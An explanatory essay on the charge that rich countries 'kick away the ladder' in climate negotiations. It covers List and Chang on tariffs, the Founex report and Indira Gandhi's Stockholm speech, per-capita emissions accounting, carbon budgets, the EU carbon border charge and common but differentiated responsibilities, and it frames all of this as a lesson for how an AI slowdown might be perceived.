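# The ladder-kicking charge in climate negotiations, and whether differentiated duties could answer suspicion of AI slowdowns

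## What does it mean to accuse rich countries of kicking away the ladder?

To accuse rich countries of kicking away the ladder is to say that they grew rich by some means and now forbid poorer countries to use it. The charge began as a complaint about trade and is now common in climate diplomacy. The industrialised countries burned coal, oil and gas for well over a century while they built their railways, factories and power stations. Countries that want to do the same today are told that the climate cannot bear it.

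An exchange from around 1990, when governments were preparing to negotiate the first climate treaty, illustrates the argument. James Gustave Speth was president of the World Resources Institute, a private research group in Washington. He wrote that if China and India merely raised their greenhouse gas emissions per person to the world average, global emissions would rise by 28 per cent, and if they matched France, by 68 per cent. Speth granted that the industrial nations had caused most of the problem and should act first, but he warned that developing countries could press this argument to the point of a "tragic stalemate". Agarwal and Narain (1991), of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, replied in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* that the West itself was talking, at most, of holding its energy use steady or trimming it a little. Would poorer countries be "allowed"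 to rise to the Western level, they asked, "or is our quota of the global atmosphere finished?"

Those negotiations produced the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992. Nearly every state has joined it, and its stated aim is to hold greenhouse gases at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. Its members meet once a year at a conference of the parties, or COP. The third COP, in 1997, produced the Kyoto Protocol, and the twenty-first, in 2015, produced the Paris Agreement. The thirty-first is in November 2026. The members decide by consensus, so if many poor countries share a suspicion, they can hold up a whole meeting.

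An AI slowdown, meaning any agreed or imposed limit on how fast companies and states develop the most capable AI systems, could raise the same suspicion. It might be a voluntary delay while developers run safety tests, a legal cap on the computing power used to train a system, or a complete halt. Its proponents are asking countries without a leading AI industry to accept a limit designed largely by countries that have one, in order to reduce a danger that all of them would share. Climate diplomats have been making roughly similar requests for decades, so their record is the obvious place to look for what eases the suspicion and what worsens it.

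### List's ladder, and Chang's

The phrase goes back to the German economist Friedrich List (1789–1846). Britain was then the leading industrial power, and its economists recommended free trade to everybody. In *National System of Political Economy* (1841), List argued that less developed economies such as Germany's needed tariffs on manufactured goods until their young industries could stand on their own, although he favoured free trade among the German states. He pointed out that Britain had built up its own manufacturing and shipping behind protective duties, and began to advocate free trade once no rival could compete with it. Someone who has reached the top, he wrote, "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up" so that nobody can follow. He described this with some admiration, adding that a nation in Britain's position "can do nothing wiser".

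Ha-Joon Chang, a development economist at Cambridge, revived the phrase 161 years later in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), where he asked how the rich countries had really become rich. He was arguing against the Washington Consensus, which Irwin (2004), reviewing the book, described as the standard advice to poor countries to keep budgets stable, open up to trade and investment, privatise and deregulate.

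Chang's evidence, which he set out again in a 2003 paper for Foreign Policy In Focus, is mostly about tariffs. Around 1820, some two generations into its Industrial Revolution, Britain still charged average duties of 45 to 55 per cent on manufactured imports. By 1875 it charged none. The United States kept its average at roughly 35 to 50 per cent through most of the nineteenth century, and its average was 48 per cent as late as 1931. Japan is the closest case in his account to a ladder that other countries actually took away, because its treaties with the European powers and the United States capped its tariffs at 5 per cent until 1911.

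This history is good evidence that the rich countries did not follow the advice they later gave, but weaker evidence that tariffs made them rich. Chang admits this in places. He calls it difficult to establish how much the Tudor monarchs' promotion of English woollen cloth mattered, though he thinks Britain could hardly have industrialised without it. Anyone who applies the ladder image to emissions faces the same problem, because showing that rich countries did something does not show that it made them rich.

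The ladder image also fits emissions imperfectly. A German tariff in 1841 cost British exporters some sales, but a coal-fired power station warms the whole planet, including the country that built it. So a rich country may have a sound reason to tell others not to develop by burning coal, even though it did so itself and even if the advice suits its interests.

### From Founex to Stockholm

The argument entered environmental diplomacy before climate change was on the agenda. Ahead of the United Nations' first large conference on the environment, held in Stockholm in 1972, many developing countries doubted that the subject had much to do with them. To address those doubts, the conference's secretary-general brought 27 experts to Founex, near Geneva, in June 1971. Gamani Corea of the Central Bank of Ceylon chaired the panel, which included economists and planners from India, Brazil, Nigeria,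 Egypt and Thailand, as well as from Europe and the United States.

The panel's report, an annex to the United Nations' *Development and Environment* (1971), starts by distinguishing industrialised countries from poor ones. In industrialised countries, the experts wrote, it is reasonable to see development as a cause of environmental problems. In poor countries the worst problems are bad water, bad housing, malnutrition and disease, and development is mostly the cure.

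They then listed what developing countries feared from the new environmental concern, and the list already contains much of the later climate dispute. Rich countries might tax or ban imports from places with looser environmental rules, with the support of domestic industries that wanted protection from competition. The panel called this "neo-protectionism". Protectionists already complained of foreign "sweated labour", and the experts expected them to complain next of a "sweated environment", an argument that would be just as fallacious and even harder to defeat. Cleaner technology might cost more, by five to twenty per cent according to the vague estimates in circulation. Aid might be diverted to pollution control in rich countries, or reach poor countries only with strict environmental conditions.

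The panel did not claim that any of this was a plot. Its members thought some of the fears might be no more than "the inherent fears of the weak" in a confrontation with the strong, and they saw opportunities too, such as new demand for natural materials in place of synthetics. But they thought it was up to the industrialised countries to reassure the poor ones, and they agreed that poor countries would need additional money. They discussed a proposal for a special fund but found it premature. The United Nations paper recommended that countries promise not to use the environment as a pretext for trade barriers, and that they work out compensation where stricter standards hurt poor countries' exports.

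Indira Gandhi (1972), then prime minister of India, made a famous version of the charge at the Stockholm conference on 14 June. She said that many advanced countries had become affluent by dominating other races and countries and by exploiting their own resources, with a head start that came from "sheer ruthlessness". India neither could nor wanted to develop that way, she argued, and respecting workers' rights and answering to voters made its progress slower and more expensive. The rich looked down on Indian poverty, she said, yet "they warn us against their own methods". She reported "grave misgivings" that the talk of ecology might be designed to distract attention from war and poverty. She compared poor countries to young people she had met on India's north-east frontier, who protested that they were left behind as museum pieces while the rest of the country modernised. Delegates from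 114 nations gave her a standing ovation, according to a dispatch from the time in The Hindu's *Mrs. Gandhi’s speech at the UN* (2022).

People remember Gandhi's speech mainly for one line, "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?" A writer for The Wire found that the line was missing from an earlier draft, so she probably added it in the last few days before she spoke. He also stressed that it was a question. Many have taken it as a plea for the right to pollute, but the rest of the speech does not support that reading. Her complaint was about who would bear the cost. She doubted the growth model that India had copied from the West, and she asked that scientists' findings on pollution be open to all nations, free of patents.

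### Counting by country or by person

Agarwal and Narain applied this complaint to climate change and expressed it in numbers. They criticized a WRI report, prepared with help from United Nations agencies, that ranked India fifth among countries contributing to global warming. They called the exercise "environmental colonialism" and had two objections to it.

They disputed some of WRI's data. WRI had used Brazil's deforestation in 1987, 8 million hectares, as the yearly average for the whole decade, although 1987 was the last year in which landholders could claim a tax credit for clearing forest. A ten-year survey put the average nearer 1.7 million. They also objected to counting methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field or draught cattle together with the exhaust of a Western car. They called the emissions of the poor "survival emissions" and those of the rich "luxury emissions".

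The deeper objection was to WRI's rule for dividing up blame. People emitted about 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at the time. Oceans, plants and soils absorbed about 17,500 million tonnes of that, and the other 13,600 million stayed in the air. WRI divided the absorption among countries in proportion to their emissions, so every country answered for the same fraction of what it emitted, about 44 per cent. Under that rule, a country that emitted more was also credited with more absorption. The United States was credited with 2,519 million tonnes, while India, with 3.4 times the population, was credited with 604 million.

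Agarwal and Narain shared it out by population instead:

net emissions = total emissions − (share of world population × total absorption)

On Agarwal and Narain's figures, India had 16.2 per cent of the world's people and was therefore entitled to roughly 2,800 million tonnes of absorption. It emitted about 1,050 million tonnes, so it added nothing to the build-up of carbon dioxide and would still have added nothing if it had doubled its emissions. The United States, with 4.7 per cent of the world's people, was entitled to about 830 million tonnes and emitted about 4,500 million. In the full calculation, countries with unused shares traded them to countries that had exceeded theirs. Agarwal and Narain did the same calculation for methane, then added each country's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that no natural process absorbs in this way.

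China and India, fourth and fifth on WRI's list, dropped out of the top fifteen. The American figure rose from 1,000 to 1,532 million tonnes of carbon equivalent. Brazil's also rose, from 610 to 1,017 million, so the method did not favour every developing country. The two authors had left WRI's emission figures unchanged, so the whole change came from the sharing rule. According to a commentary in the India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, counting by person raised the developed countries' share of the blame from 52.6 to 67 per cent, and better deforestation data raised it to 78.5 per cent.

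Not everyone who shared Agarwal and Narain's concerns liked their language. Down To Earth, the Indian magazine that printed a round of replies, ran Zhao Songqiao's under a heading that called "environmental colonialism" too strong a term. Their arithmetic is also dated in one respect, because it treats the yearly absorption as an allowance that people can go on using for ever. Scientists now work mostly with a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit, such as 1.5 or 2 degrees. Carbon dioxide lasts so long in the air that the running total matters more than any one year's emissions. Whatever one country uses is gone for the rest, which makes it more important how the budget is shared. Agarwal and Narain already cited a Californian study which found that, depending on the method, the industrialised countries had either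 used up their quota until 2100 or would do so by 1997.

### Motive, effect and delivery

The same Californian study warned of a colonialism in which others use the climate issue "inadvertently or deliberately" to push old agendas against the developing countries. Inadvertent and deliberate harm are different offences, but people who make the ladder-kicking charge often fail to distinguish them. The charge contains three complaints. The first is that the limit is meant to hold rivals back. The second is that it holds them back whatever anyone intended. The third is that the compensation offered with the limit will not arrive. A government can be guilty of one and innocent of another, so each complaint needs its own evidence.

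Motive is the hardest part of the charge to prove. The best evidence would be what the people behind a limit say to their own side. Chang quotes Richard Cobden, who led the campaign to repeal the Corn Laws, Britain's duties on imported grain. Cobden wrote that American and German factories had flourished because expensive British food gave an advantage to foreign manufacturers, who could feed their workers more cheaply. Chang takes this to show that British free traders hoped to slow industry abroad. It is evidence of that, but Cobden was also trying to win over the British public, and one campaigner's argument does not settle why Parliament voted as it did. List tried a similar test on a British envoy's report about the German customs union. He noted that the passages meant for Parliament were full of statistics on how well German industry was doing under tariffs, while those meant to talk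 the Germans out of tariffs offered only assertions.

When there are no documents to go on, one can look at conduct. A country that accepts the limit first, and gives something up to do so, gives others a reason to believe it. Agarwal and Narain thought the United States failed this test because its government would not even discuss holding its energy use steady.

Economists can study a limit's effect on a poor country without knowing the motives behind it. They compare the country's growth, energy costs and exports under the limit with what these would have been without it. They have to estimate the latter, and much of the disagreement is about those estimates. The Founex panel cautioned that some exports, such as lead and high-sulphur fuel, would lose buyers because of changes in technology, not because of any rule. If the limit prevents damage to the poor country itself, as a climate limit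 does, the comparison should include that benefit.

The complaint about delivery seems the easiest to check, because promises of money leave a record of how much was due, by when, and how much arrived, but it is harder to tell whether the money is new. The Founex experts insisted that any funds be clearly recognisable as additional to existing aid, since a donor can otherwise relabel an old grant and call the promise kept. Agarwal and Narain had little faith in such promises. They wrote that the United States had agreed to a "paltry" fund for the ozone treaty in 1990 only under European pressure, and that it would resist paying "ecological reparations" for the climate. They proposed a global system of tradeable permits, in which a country that emits less than its share per person sells the remainder to countries that emit more. Poor countries would then be paid for something they owned instead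 of waiting for a gift.

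## Do emissions limits deny poor countries the growth that rich countries had?

The charge that emissions limits deny poor countries growth rests on four premises: rich countries used up most of the atmosphere's room for carbon dioxide, they grew rich by doing so, poor countries must emit in the same way to grow, and emissions limits prevent them from doing it. The first two are largely true. The third was nearly true in 1991 and is weaker now, though it still holds for some industries and in places where borrowing is expensive. The fourth needs the most care because most of the limits that affect poor countries come from outside the climate treaties.

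### Who filled the atmosphere

Each November, an international team of scientists publishes the Global Carbon Budget, an account of how much carbon dioxide people emit and where it goes. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), which summarises the latest edition, projects that fossil fuels and cement will emit 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026, 0.4 per cent less than in 2025. The fall is partly due to the Iran conflict, which raised the price of oil. Emissions are falling by 1.3 per cent in the United States, 1.5 per cent in the European Union and 0.9 per cent in China, and rising by 4.4 per cent in India.

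The running totals below for the United States, China and India come from The Guardian's *Historical cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since 1850* (2026), and those for the EU and Africa are approximate. The yearly rates for the same three countries use the 2024 emissions listed in PWOnlyIAS's *Global Carbon Budget*, an Indian study guide. The EU's rate uses its 6 per cent share of world emissions, as reported in *Global carbon budget* (2026) by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The per-person figures use today's populations.

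| | Fossil CO2 since 1850 (billion tonnes) | Per person alive today (tonnes) | Per person per year now (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 435 | 1,240 | 14 |
| European Union | about 300 | 670 | 5 |
| China | 285 | 200 | 8.5 |
| India | 66 | 45 | 2.2 |
| Africa | about 50 | 33 | 1 |

Emissions per person vary widely within Africa. In Chad, Niger and the Central African Republic, people emit around 0.1 tonnes each a year, according to Our World in Data's *CO₂ emissions*, so an average American emits as much in two days as a person in Niger does in a year. These yearly rates count emissions where they occur, so the emissions from making an imported car are assigned to the country that made it. They also leave out deforestation. Carbon Brief's *World’s biggest historic polluter* includes land use, which raises the American historical total to 542 billion tonnes and puts China (13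 per cent of the world total) slightly ahead of the EU (12 per cent). Divided by today's population, the American total is still about 7 times China's and 25 times India's.

The first premise holds if "rich countries" means the United States and Europe and the measure is emissions per person. It is less secure as a claim about blocs of developed and developing countries. *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026) compared the main datasets and found that the Annex I countries, the 42 that the 1992 convention lists as industrialised, produced 49 to 51 per cent of all greenhouse gas emissions since 1850. The 23 of them that also have a formal duty to provide climate finance produced 36 to 39 per cent. Beynon had earlier asked dozens of colleagues and contacts, including some climate negotiators, to guess the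 share of those 23 countries. Virtually all of them guessed at least 60 per cent, and most guessed more than 75.

The Annex I share depends on which emissions one counts. It rises to 62 per cent if one counts only carbon dioxide and leaves out land use. The share for all gases falls to between 36 and 39 per cent if one starts in 1990, when the UN's climate science panel published its first report, because 40 to 45 per cent of all emissions since 1850 have come after that date. Attributing colonies' emissions to the colonial power adds only about 5 percentage points, and counting the emissions from making imported goods adds only 2 or 3.

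Beynon and colleagues think that adding up per-person totals is the wrong way to assign responsibility among groups of countries. If Belgium were split into two halves, each with half the people and half the emissions, the effect on the climate would be the same, but the group's sum would include Belgium's per-person figure twice. Splitting all 23 countries this way would raise their share from between 19 and 25 per cent to between 32 and 40 per cent. This is a sound objection to that sum, but it does not apply to Agarwal and Narain's method of equal allowances per person.

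The anthropologist Jason Hickel used a similar method in 2020. He divided a safe total of emissions equally per person and found that Annex I countries were responsible for 90 per cent of the overshoot, as Beynon and colleagues report. His figures stop in 2015, which makes China look better. Ritchie (2026) updated the exercise in *Which Countries Have Exceeded Their Carbon Budgets?* and found that the 23 finance-giving countries, with about 16 per cent of the world's people, account for 60 to 66 per cent of the excess. Their share has fallen steadily for a decade. China and the Gulf states, which the convention does not list as industrialised, are now among the largest overshooters.

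### An equal share of what is left

The complaint is also about the future, as in Agarwal and Narain's question of whether poor countries' quota is finished. The Global Carbon Budget puts the remaining budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5 degrees of warming at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. CSIRO gives budgets of 510 billion tonnes for 1.7 degrees and 1,035 billion for 2 degrees.

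Suppose that the world's 8.3 billion people divide this equally and ignore everything that anyone emitted before. Then:

years left = (remaining budget ÷ world population) ÷ emissions per person per year

Splitting the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 degrees equally would give each person about 18 tonnes (150 billion tonnes ÷ 8.3 billion people). An American emitting 14 tonnes a year would use that up in about fifteen months, and an Indian emitting 2.2 tonnes in a little over eight years.

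| Limit | Share per person (tonnes) | Years at the American rate | Years at the Indian rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 18 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| 1.7°C | 61 | 4.4 | 28 |
| 2°C | 125 | 8.9 | 57 |

The figures in the Indian column are too high, since they assume that India's emissions stay where they are. Those emissions have grown by 3.5 per cent a year over the past decade. If that continues, and the population grows by a little under 1 per cent a year, the 57 years shrink to about 35. The growth makes little difference for 1.5 degrees, because even an equal share would be used up by the mid-2030s.

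The calculation supports a narrower conclusion than the ladder-kicking charge. No country, India included, could repeat America's path within any of these budgets. The 1.5-degree budget is now so small that sharing it fairly would give poor countries little room to burn more fuel, but it would give them a claim on countries that have used more than their share. Beynon and his colleagues note his earlier estimate that today's unequal emissions amount to a transfer from poorer to richer countries of between $500 billion and $3.7 trillion a year. The range is wide because the estimate depends on the price put on a tonne of carbon.

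### Subsistence, luxury and the energy for a decent life

The best-known moral version of the complaint is "Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions" (1993), by the American philosopher Henry Shue. Shue took up Agarwal and Narain's distinction between survival and luxury emissions, calling the first kind subsistence emissions. These come from things people need for a minimally decent life, such as growing rice or cooking dinner. Luxury emissions come from things people could give up without falling below that level. Some economists wanted a treaty that treated every tonne of every gas alike, so that the world would make its cheapest cuts first. Shue objected that the cheapest cuts might be in poor farmers' fields, and argued that it would be unjust to make some people give up necessities so that others could keep luxuries.

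The distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions is clear at the extremes but vague in the middle. A refrigerator in Lagos is perhaps a necessity, but a new steelworks in Odisha is neither subsistence nor luxury. This matters because the ladder-kicking charge is about getting rich, while Shue's principle protects only a minimum standard of living. A country permanently guaranteed its subsistence emissions could still reasonably complain that nobody would let it industrialise.

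*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a decent life requires about 15 gigajoules of energy per person per year. This covers needs such as about 15 square metres of housing per person, clean hot and cold water, food, a phone, schools, hospitals and several thousand kilometres of travel a year, all supplied with the most efficient technology available. For everyone alive in 2050, the total is 149 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules), about 60 per cent less than the world uses today. *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world* (Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues, 2021) starts from current gaps in living standards and reaches a similar figure of 156 exajoules a year, plus a one-off 290 exajoules to build the missing homes, roads and power lines.

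If people got their 15 gigajoules by burning oil directly, they would emit about 1.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide each, or around 4 tonnes if all of it came as electricity from coal. India's current average is between these figures. Providing a decent minimum for everyone would therefore produce a modest share of current world emissions, even with dirty fuels, provided that people used efficient equipment and shared the energy far more equally than any large country does today. Both conditions would be hard to meet, and governments do not plan their economies around a minimum.

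A more realistic target is the amount of energy people need to live well. *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (Jackson and colleagues, 2022) compared 140 countries on nine measures, such as life expectancy, infant mortality and access to electricity. Most measures improved with energy use up to about 75 gigajoules of primary energy per person a year, which counts fuel before losses in power stations, and then levelled off. The world average was 79. With today's mix of fuels, using 75 gigajoules emits about 4.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, twice India's emissions per person. Poor countries do not need to emit as much as America to live well, but with the present fuel mix many of them would need to emit several times what they emit now.

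### Can cheap solar and wind remove the conflict?

Shue himself later pointed out that people need energy, and that they need emissions only because fossil fuels supply most of it. If clean energy is as cheap as coal, a limit on emissions no longer limits growth.

There is good evidence that countries are starting to grow without increasing their emissions. CSIRO reports that 40 economies cut their fossil emissions significantly while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the decade before. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) describes a companion study which found that solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Half of the avoided emissions are in China, which suggests that clean energy can serve a country that is still building its infrastructure. But the 40 economies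 produce only 26 per cent of fossil emissions, and a country that already has its roads, steel and housing can cut emissions more easily than one that has yet to build them.

India's recent record leaves the question unsettled. The Financial Express' *Growing the economy, shrinking the carbon footprint* (2026) reports that India's greenhouse gas emissions fell by 0.2 per cent in 2025 while its economy grew by about 7.6 per cent, the first such fall in a year of growth for 25 years. But its carbon dioxide emissions are projected to rise by 4.4 per cent in 2026. The Indian Express' *Global carbon emissions are set to fall* (2026) attributes much of this change to weather, as a wet spring reduced demand for cooling in 2025 and a hot, dry year increased it in 2026. Analysts at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air found that emissions from Indian power stations in the first half of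 2026 were back where they had been two years earlier, while steel and cement pushed the total up. Solar power can replace coal more easily in power stations than in blast furnaces.

Africa has a different problem, the high cost of borrowing. The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich governments, estimated in *Africa Energy Outlook 2022* that the continent has 60 per cent of the world's best solar resources but 1 per cent of the world's installed solar capacity. A solar farm has no fuel bill, so nearly all of its cost comes at the start and the owner must borrow to pay it. The International Renewable Energy Agency, in its cost report for 2024, assumed a cost of capital of 3.8 per cent in Europe and 12 per cent in Africa. If a plant costs 1,000 dollars per kilowatt and the loan is repaid over 25 years, the yearly payment per kilowatt is 63 dollars at the European rate and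 128 dollars at the African one. The same panels can therefore produce more expensive electricity in Africa, even with more sunlight. A gas-fired plant costs less to build and more to run, so high interest rates favour gas.

Restrictions on lending matter more to many African governments than emissions targets do. At the Glasgow COP in 2021, more than thirty governments and public banks promised to stop financing fossil fuel projects abroad by the end of 2022, with limited exceptions. Yemi Osinbajo, then vice-president of Nigeria, had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that such bans would hurt the countries least to blame for climate change. Figures from the International Energy Agency support him as far as the climate is concerned. It calculated that if Africa produced all the gas it had discovered but not yet developed, the emissions over thirty years would raise its share of the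 world's historical total to just 3.5 per cent.

European conduct made the complaint worse. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut its gas deliveries, Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, went to Senegal to discuss buying African gas. A government that is reluctant to pay for gas plants in Senegal but wants to import Senegalese gas is open to the charge of kicking away the ladder in a way that a treaty target never was. Still, there are reasons to be cautious about gas, since a plant lasts for decades, fuel prices are volatile, and solar panels are getting cheaper. The research group Ember found that African imports of solar panels rose by 60 per cent in the year to June 2025, largely without help from public lenders. The best answer to Osinbajo would have been cheap loans for solar power and grids, on a scale that matched what the lenders were withdrawing from gas.

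### Who fought the limits

Heavy industries in rich countries opposed emissions limits, which one would not expect if those countries had designed the limits to hold back competitors. American oil, coal and car companies, including Exxon, Ford and General Motors, belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that campaigned against binding cuts throughout the 1990s. Before the Kyoto meeting in 1997, industry groups paid for a large advertising campaign against the treaty, and one of their main complaints was that it would bind America and leave China and India free. The US Senate voted 95 to 0 that summer against any agreement of that kind. American industrialists evidently thought that limits would help their competitors in poor countries. According to Carbon Brief, the United States is now pulling out of the climate convention altogether, so it can hardly be using the convention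 to hold back competitors.

This is strong evidence against the complaint about motive as it applies to the treaties, but weaker evidence about any particular rule. An industry that has lost the fight against a limit at home has good reason to want the same limit on imports, as the Founex panel predicted in 1971, and European industries are now in that position.

### The EU's carbon border charge

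The EU makes its power stations and heavy industries hold a tradable allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, which puts a price on carbon. Steelmakers and cement producers complained that foreign competitors paid no such price, and for years the EU gave them most of their allowances free. The carbon border charge, officially the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, is meant to replace those free allowances. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 importers only had to report emissions, and since 1 January 2026 they have owed money on them.

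The importer buys one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide released in making the goods, at the average price of EU allowances. In simplified form:

charge = (emissions per tonne of product − free allowances a European plant would get) × EU carbon price − carbon price already paid abroad

India's steel ministry puts the country's average emissions at about 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of crude steel. In 2026 European plants still receive 97.5 per cent of their free allowances, so if the EU benchmark is 1.4 tonnes, an importer pays for 2.5 − 1.365 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of Indian steel. At a carbon price of 75 euros, that is about 85 euros. By 2034 the free allowances will be gone, and the charge at the same carbon price will be about 188 euros. Importers who cannot prove their steel's actual emissions must use default values, which the EU sets deliberately high.

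Only a few countries depend heavily on selling these goods to Europe. China, Turkey, Russia, Ukraine and India are among the biggest suppliers, but the sums are small for a large economy. The Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, which published Agarwal and Narain's pamphlet, estimated in 2024 that the charge would equal a 25 per cent tax on the Indian goods it covers, or 0.05 per cent of India's GDP.

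Small economies can be more exposed to the EU's border charge. The African Climate Foundation and the London School of Economics (2023) estimated that it could cut Africa's aluminium exports to the EU by up to 13.9 per cent, and its iron and steel exports by 8.2 per cent. Mozambique was the usual example, because its Mozal smelter sold much of its aluminium to Europe. In December 2025, however, the smelter's owner, South32, announced that it would mothball the plant because it could not agree a price for electricity, which had little to do with the border charge.

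The EU's carbon border levy exempts Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, which belong to the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it, but it does not exempt the poorest countries. An amendment in 2025 exempted anyone importing less than 50 tonnes a year, which spares most small traders in Europe but doesn't help a smelter abroad. The EU feared that exempting poor countries would attract polluting factories to them or let others route exports through them. Grace periods, or a cap on the volume each poor country could export without paying the levy, would have addressed much of that concern.

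The EU keeps the revenue. The European Commission, its executive, has proposed that three-quarters go to the EU's own budget and the rest to member states, and expects the budget to receive roughly 1.4 billion euros a year from 2028. In 2022 the European Parliament asked the EU to give the least developed countries at least as much in climate aid as it raised from the certificates. The final law offers them support in general terms but sets no amount.

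The EU defends its border charge on three grounds. The charge treats foreign and European steel alike, so it favours neither. Without it, factories would move to countries with looser rules and raise emissions there, which economists call carbon leakage. And an exporting country can keep the money by putting its own price on carbon, which the importer then deducts from the charge. The deduction has had some effect, and Turkey and India have both been setting up carbon markets. The leakage argument is plausible, but the effect is modest. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, estimated in 2021 that a border charge of 44 dollars a tonne would reduce leakage from 13.3 per cent to 5.2 per cent of the EU's cuts, but lower world emissions by only about 0.1 per cent. In the same model, the incomes of developing countries fell by 5.9 billion dollars and those of rich countries rose by 2.5 billion.

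India objects mainly on the first ground. The EU charges Indian and German steel the same price per tonne of emissions, but under the climate convention, countries at different stages of development owe different amounts. Charging the European price at the border therefore makes an Indian producer carry a European duty. India also objects, correctly, that the charge is unilateral. Russia opened a dispute over it at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. When India and the EU concluded a trade agreement in January 2026, India won no exemption, only an assurance that any flexibility the EU later gave another country would extend to India.

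The evidence on motive is mixed. Europe's steelmakers supported a border charge but wanted to keep their free allowances alongside it. The law takes those allowances away, so European plants will pay more than before, which counts against simple protectionism. The climate argument was real, but when EU leaders asked for the charge in July 2020, they asked for it as a source of revenue to help repay their borrowing for the pandemic recovery. The complaint about the charge's effects is sound, but the effects are small for most countries. The revenue would be the easiest part to fix, because a charge that sent its proceeds back to the exporting countries would still discourage dirty steel and would be much harder to call a tax on the poor.

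For several years developing countries tried to put such measures on the COP agenda, and the EU replied that trade belonged at the World Trade Organization. The two sides compromised at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. The final decision repeated a line from the 1992 convention, that climate measures, including unilateral ones, should not be a means of arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. It also set up dialogues on trade and climate at the mid-year negotiating sessions of 2026, 2027 and 2028, and a high-level event in 2028 to exchange experiences. The World Trade Organization, UNCTAD and the International Trade Centre will take part in the dialogues, which can produce a report but cannot change the EU's law. The dialogues will also end before the charge is large, since European plants lose only a tenth of their free allowances by 2028 and nearly half by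 2030.

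## How were duties divided between rich and poor countries at Rio and Kyoto?

India's objection to the European border charge relies on a principle that governments adopted in June 1992 at the Earth Summit, a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. The principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities" (CBDR), means that all states share a duty to protect the environment but owe different amounts. It appears in both the conference's Rio Declaration, a list of 27 principles without legal force, and the climate convention, a binding treaty that governments signed there.

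### Contribution and capacity

Under Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states have "common but differentiated responsibilities" because of their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries also acknowledge a responsibility based on the pressure their societies put on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command". Principle 7 therefore gives two grounds for unequal duties: contribution, meaning that those who did more of the damage should do more to repair it, and capacity, meaning that those who have more money and technology should do more.

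Past emissions and wealth are both grounds for giving the United States heavy duties, but they conflict for some other countries. Ukraine in the 1990s had a long history of heavy emissions and very little money, while Singapore was rich and had emitted little in total.

Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou and their colleagues combined the two grounds in a proposal called Greenhouse Development Rights, whose second edition appeared in 2008:

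share of the world's duty = ½ × share of responsibility + ½ × share of capacity

The Greenhouse Development Rights framework measured responsibility by emissions since 1990 and capacity by income. It averaged the two to set each country's share of the global effort. It left out the income and emissions of anyone living on less than 7,500 dollars a year, so poor people owed nothing wherever they lived. For 2010, the United States had about 36 per cent of the responsibility and 30 per cent of the capacity, so its share of the effort was 33 per cent. Russia had 4.9 per cent of the responsibility and 2.7 per cent of the capacity, so its share was 3.8 per cent. China's share was 5.5 per cent and India's was 0.5 per cent. The equal weights and the starting year are choices, and an earlier start would have increased the American and European shares.

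Developing countries had wanted a blunter Principle 7. An earlier United Nations draft, which they proposed, named production and consumption, mainly in rich countries, as the major cause of the world's environmental decline. The final text refers only to "pressures". The United States still objected. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, every other government agreed to leave the declaration's wording alone, so the United States issued a written statement at the last session. It rejected any reading of Principle 7 that implied international obligations or liabilities for the United States, or any reduction in the responsibilities of developing countries. It accepted that developed countries had a special leadership role, which it based on their industrial development, wealth and technical expertise.

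The American government was thus willing to lead because it was rich, but not because it had caused the damage. It drew this distinction because a country that admits to causing harm may face a claim for compensation, while one that helps because it is rich can decide for itself how much to give. The term CBDR is still contentious. Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, reported that ministers at a United Nations meeting in 2025 reaffirmed all the Rio principles without mentioning CBDR by name.

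### Should people pay for what their ancestors emitted?

Eric Posner and David Weisbach, law professors at the University of Chicago, set out the main objection to basing duties on past emissions in *Climate Change Justice* (2010). They treated the idea as a claim of corrective justice, under which someone who wrongfully injures another must compensate them, and argued that climate change fits that model badly. Many of the emitters are dead, most of the victims are not yet born, and for most of the industrial era nobody knew enough about warming to be negligent. Making today's Americans, some of them recent immigrants, pay for coal burned in 1900 would blame them for what other people did.

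Posner and Weisbach did not deny that rich countries should help poor ones, but they thought ordinary aid would do this better than a climate treaty. A treaty's concessions go to governments with large emissions or large populations, and the poorest people may see little of the benefit. They also argued that states join only treaties they believe will leave them better off.

One reply is that states outlive their citizens. British taxpayers, including recent immigrants, were still paying off First World War bonds in 2015. People rarely call this collective blame, since the state that borrowed the money still exists and its residents still benefit from it. Henry Shue similarly argued in 1999 that people in industrial countries have a connection to past emissions because they inherited wealth that those emissions helped to create. He added that it would be unfair to punish people for damage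 they could not foresee, but not to hold them responsible for cleaning it up.

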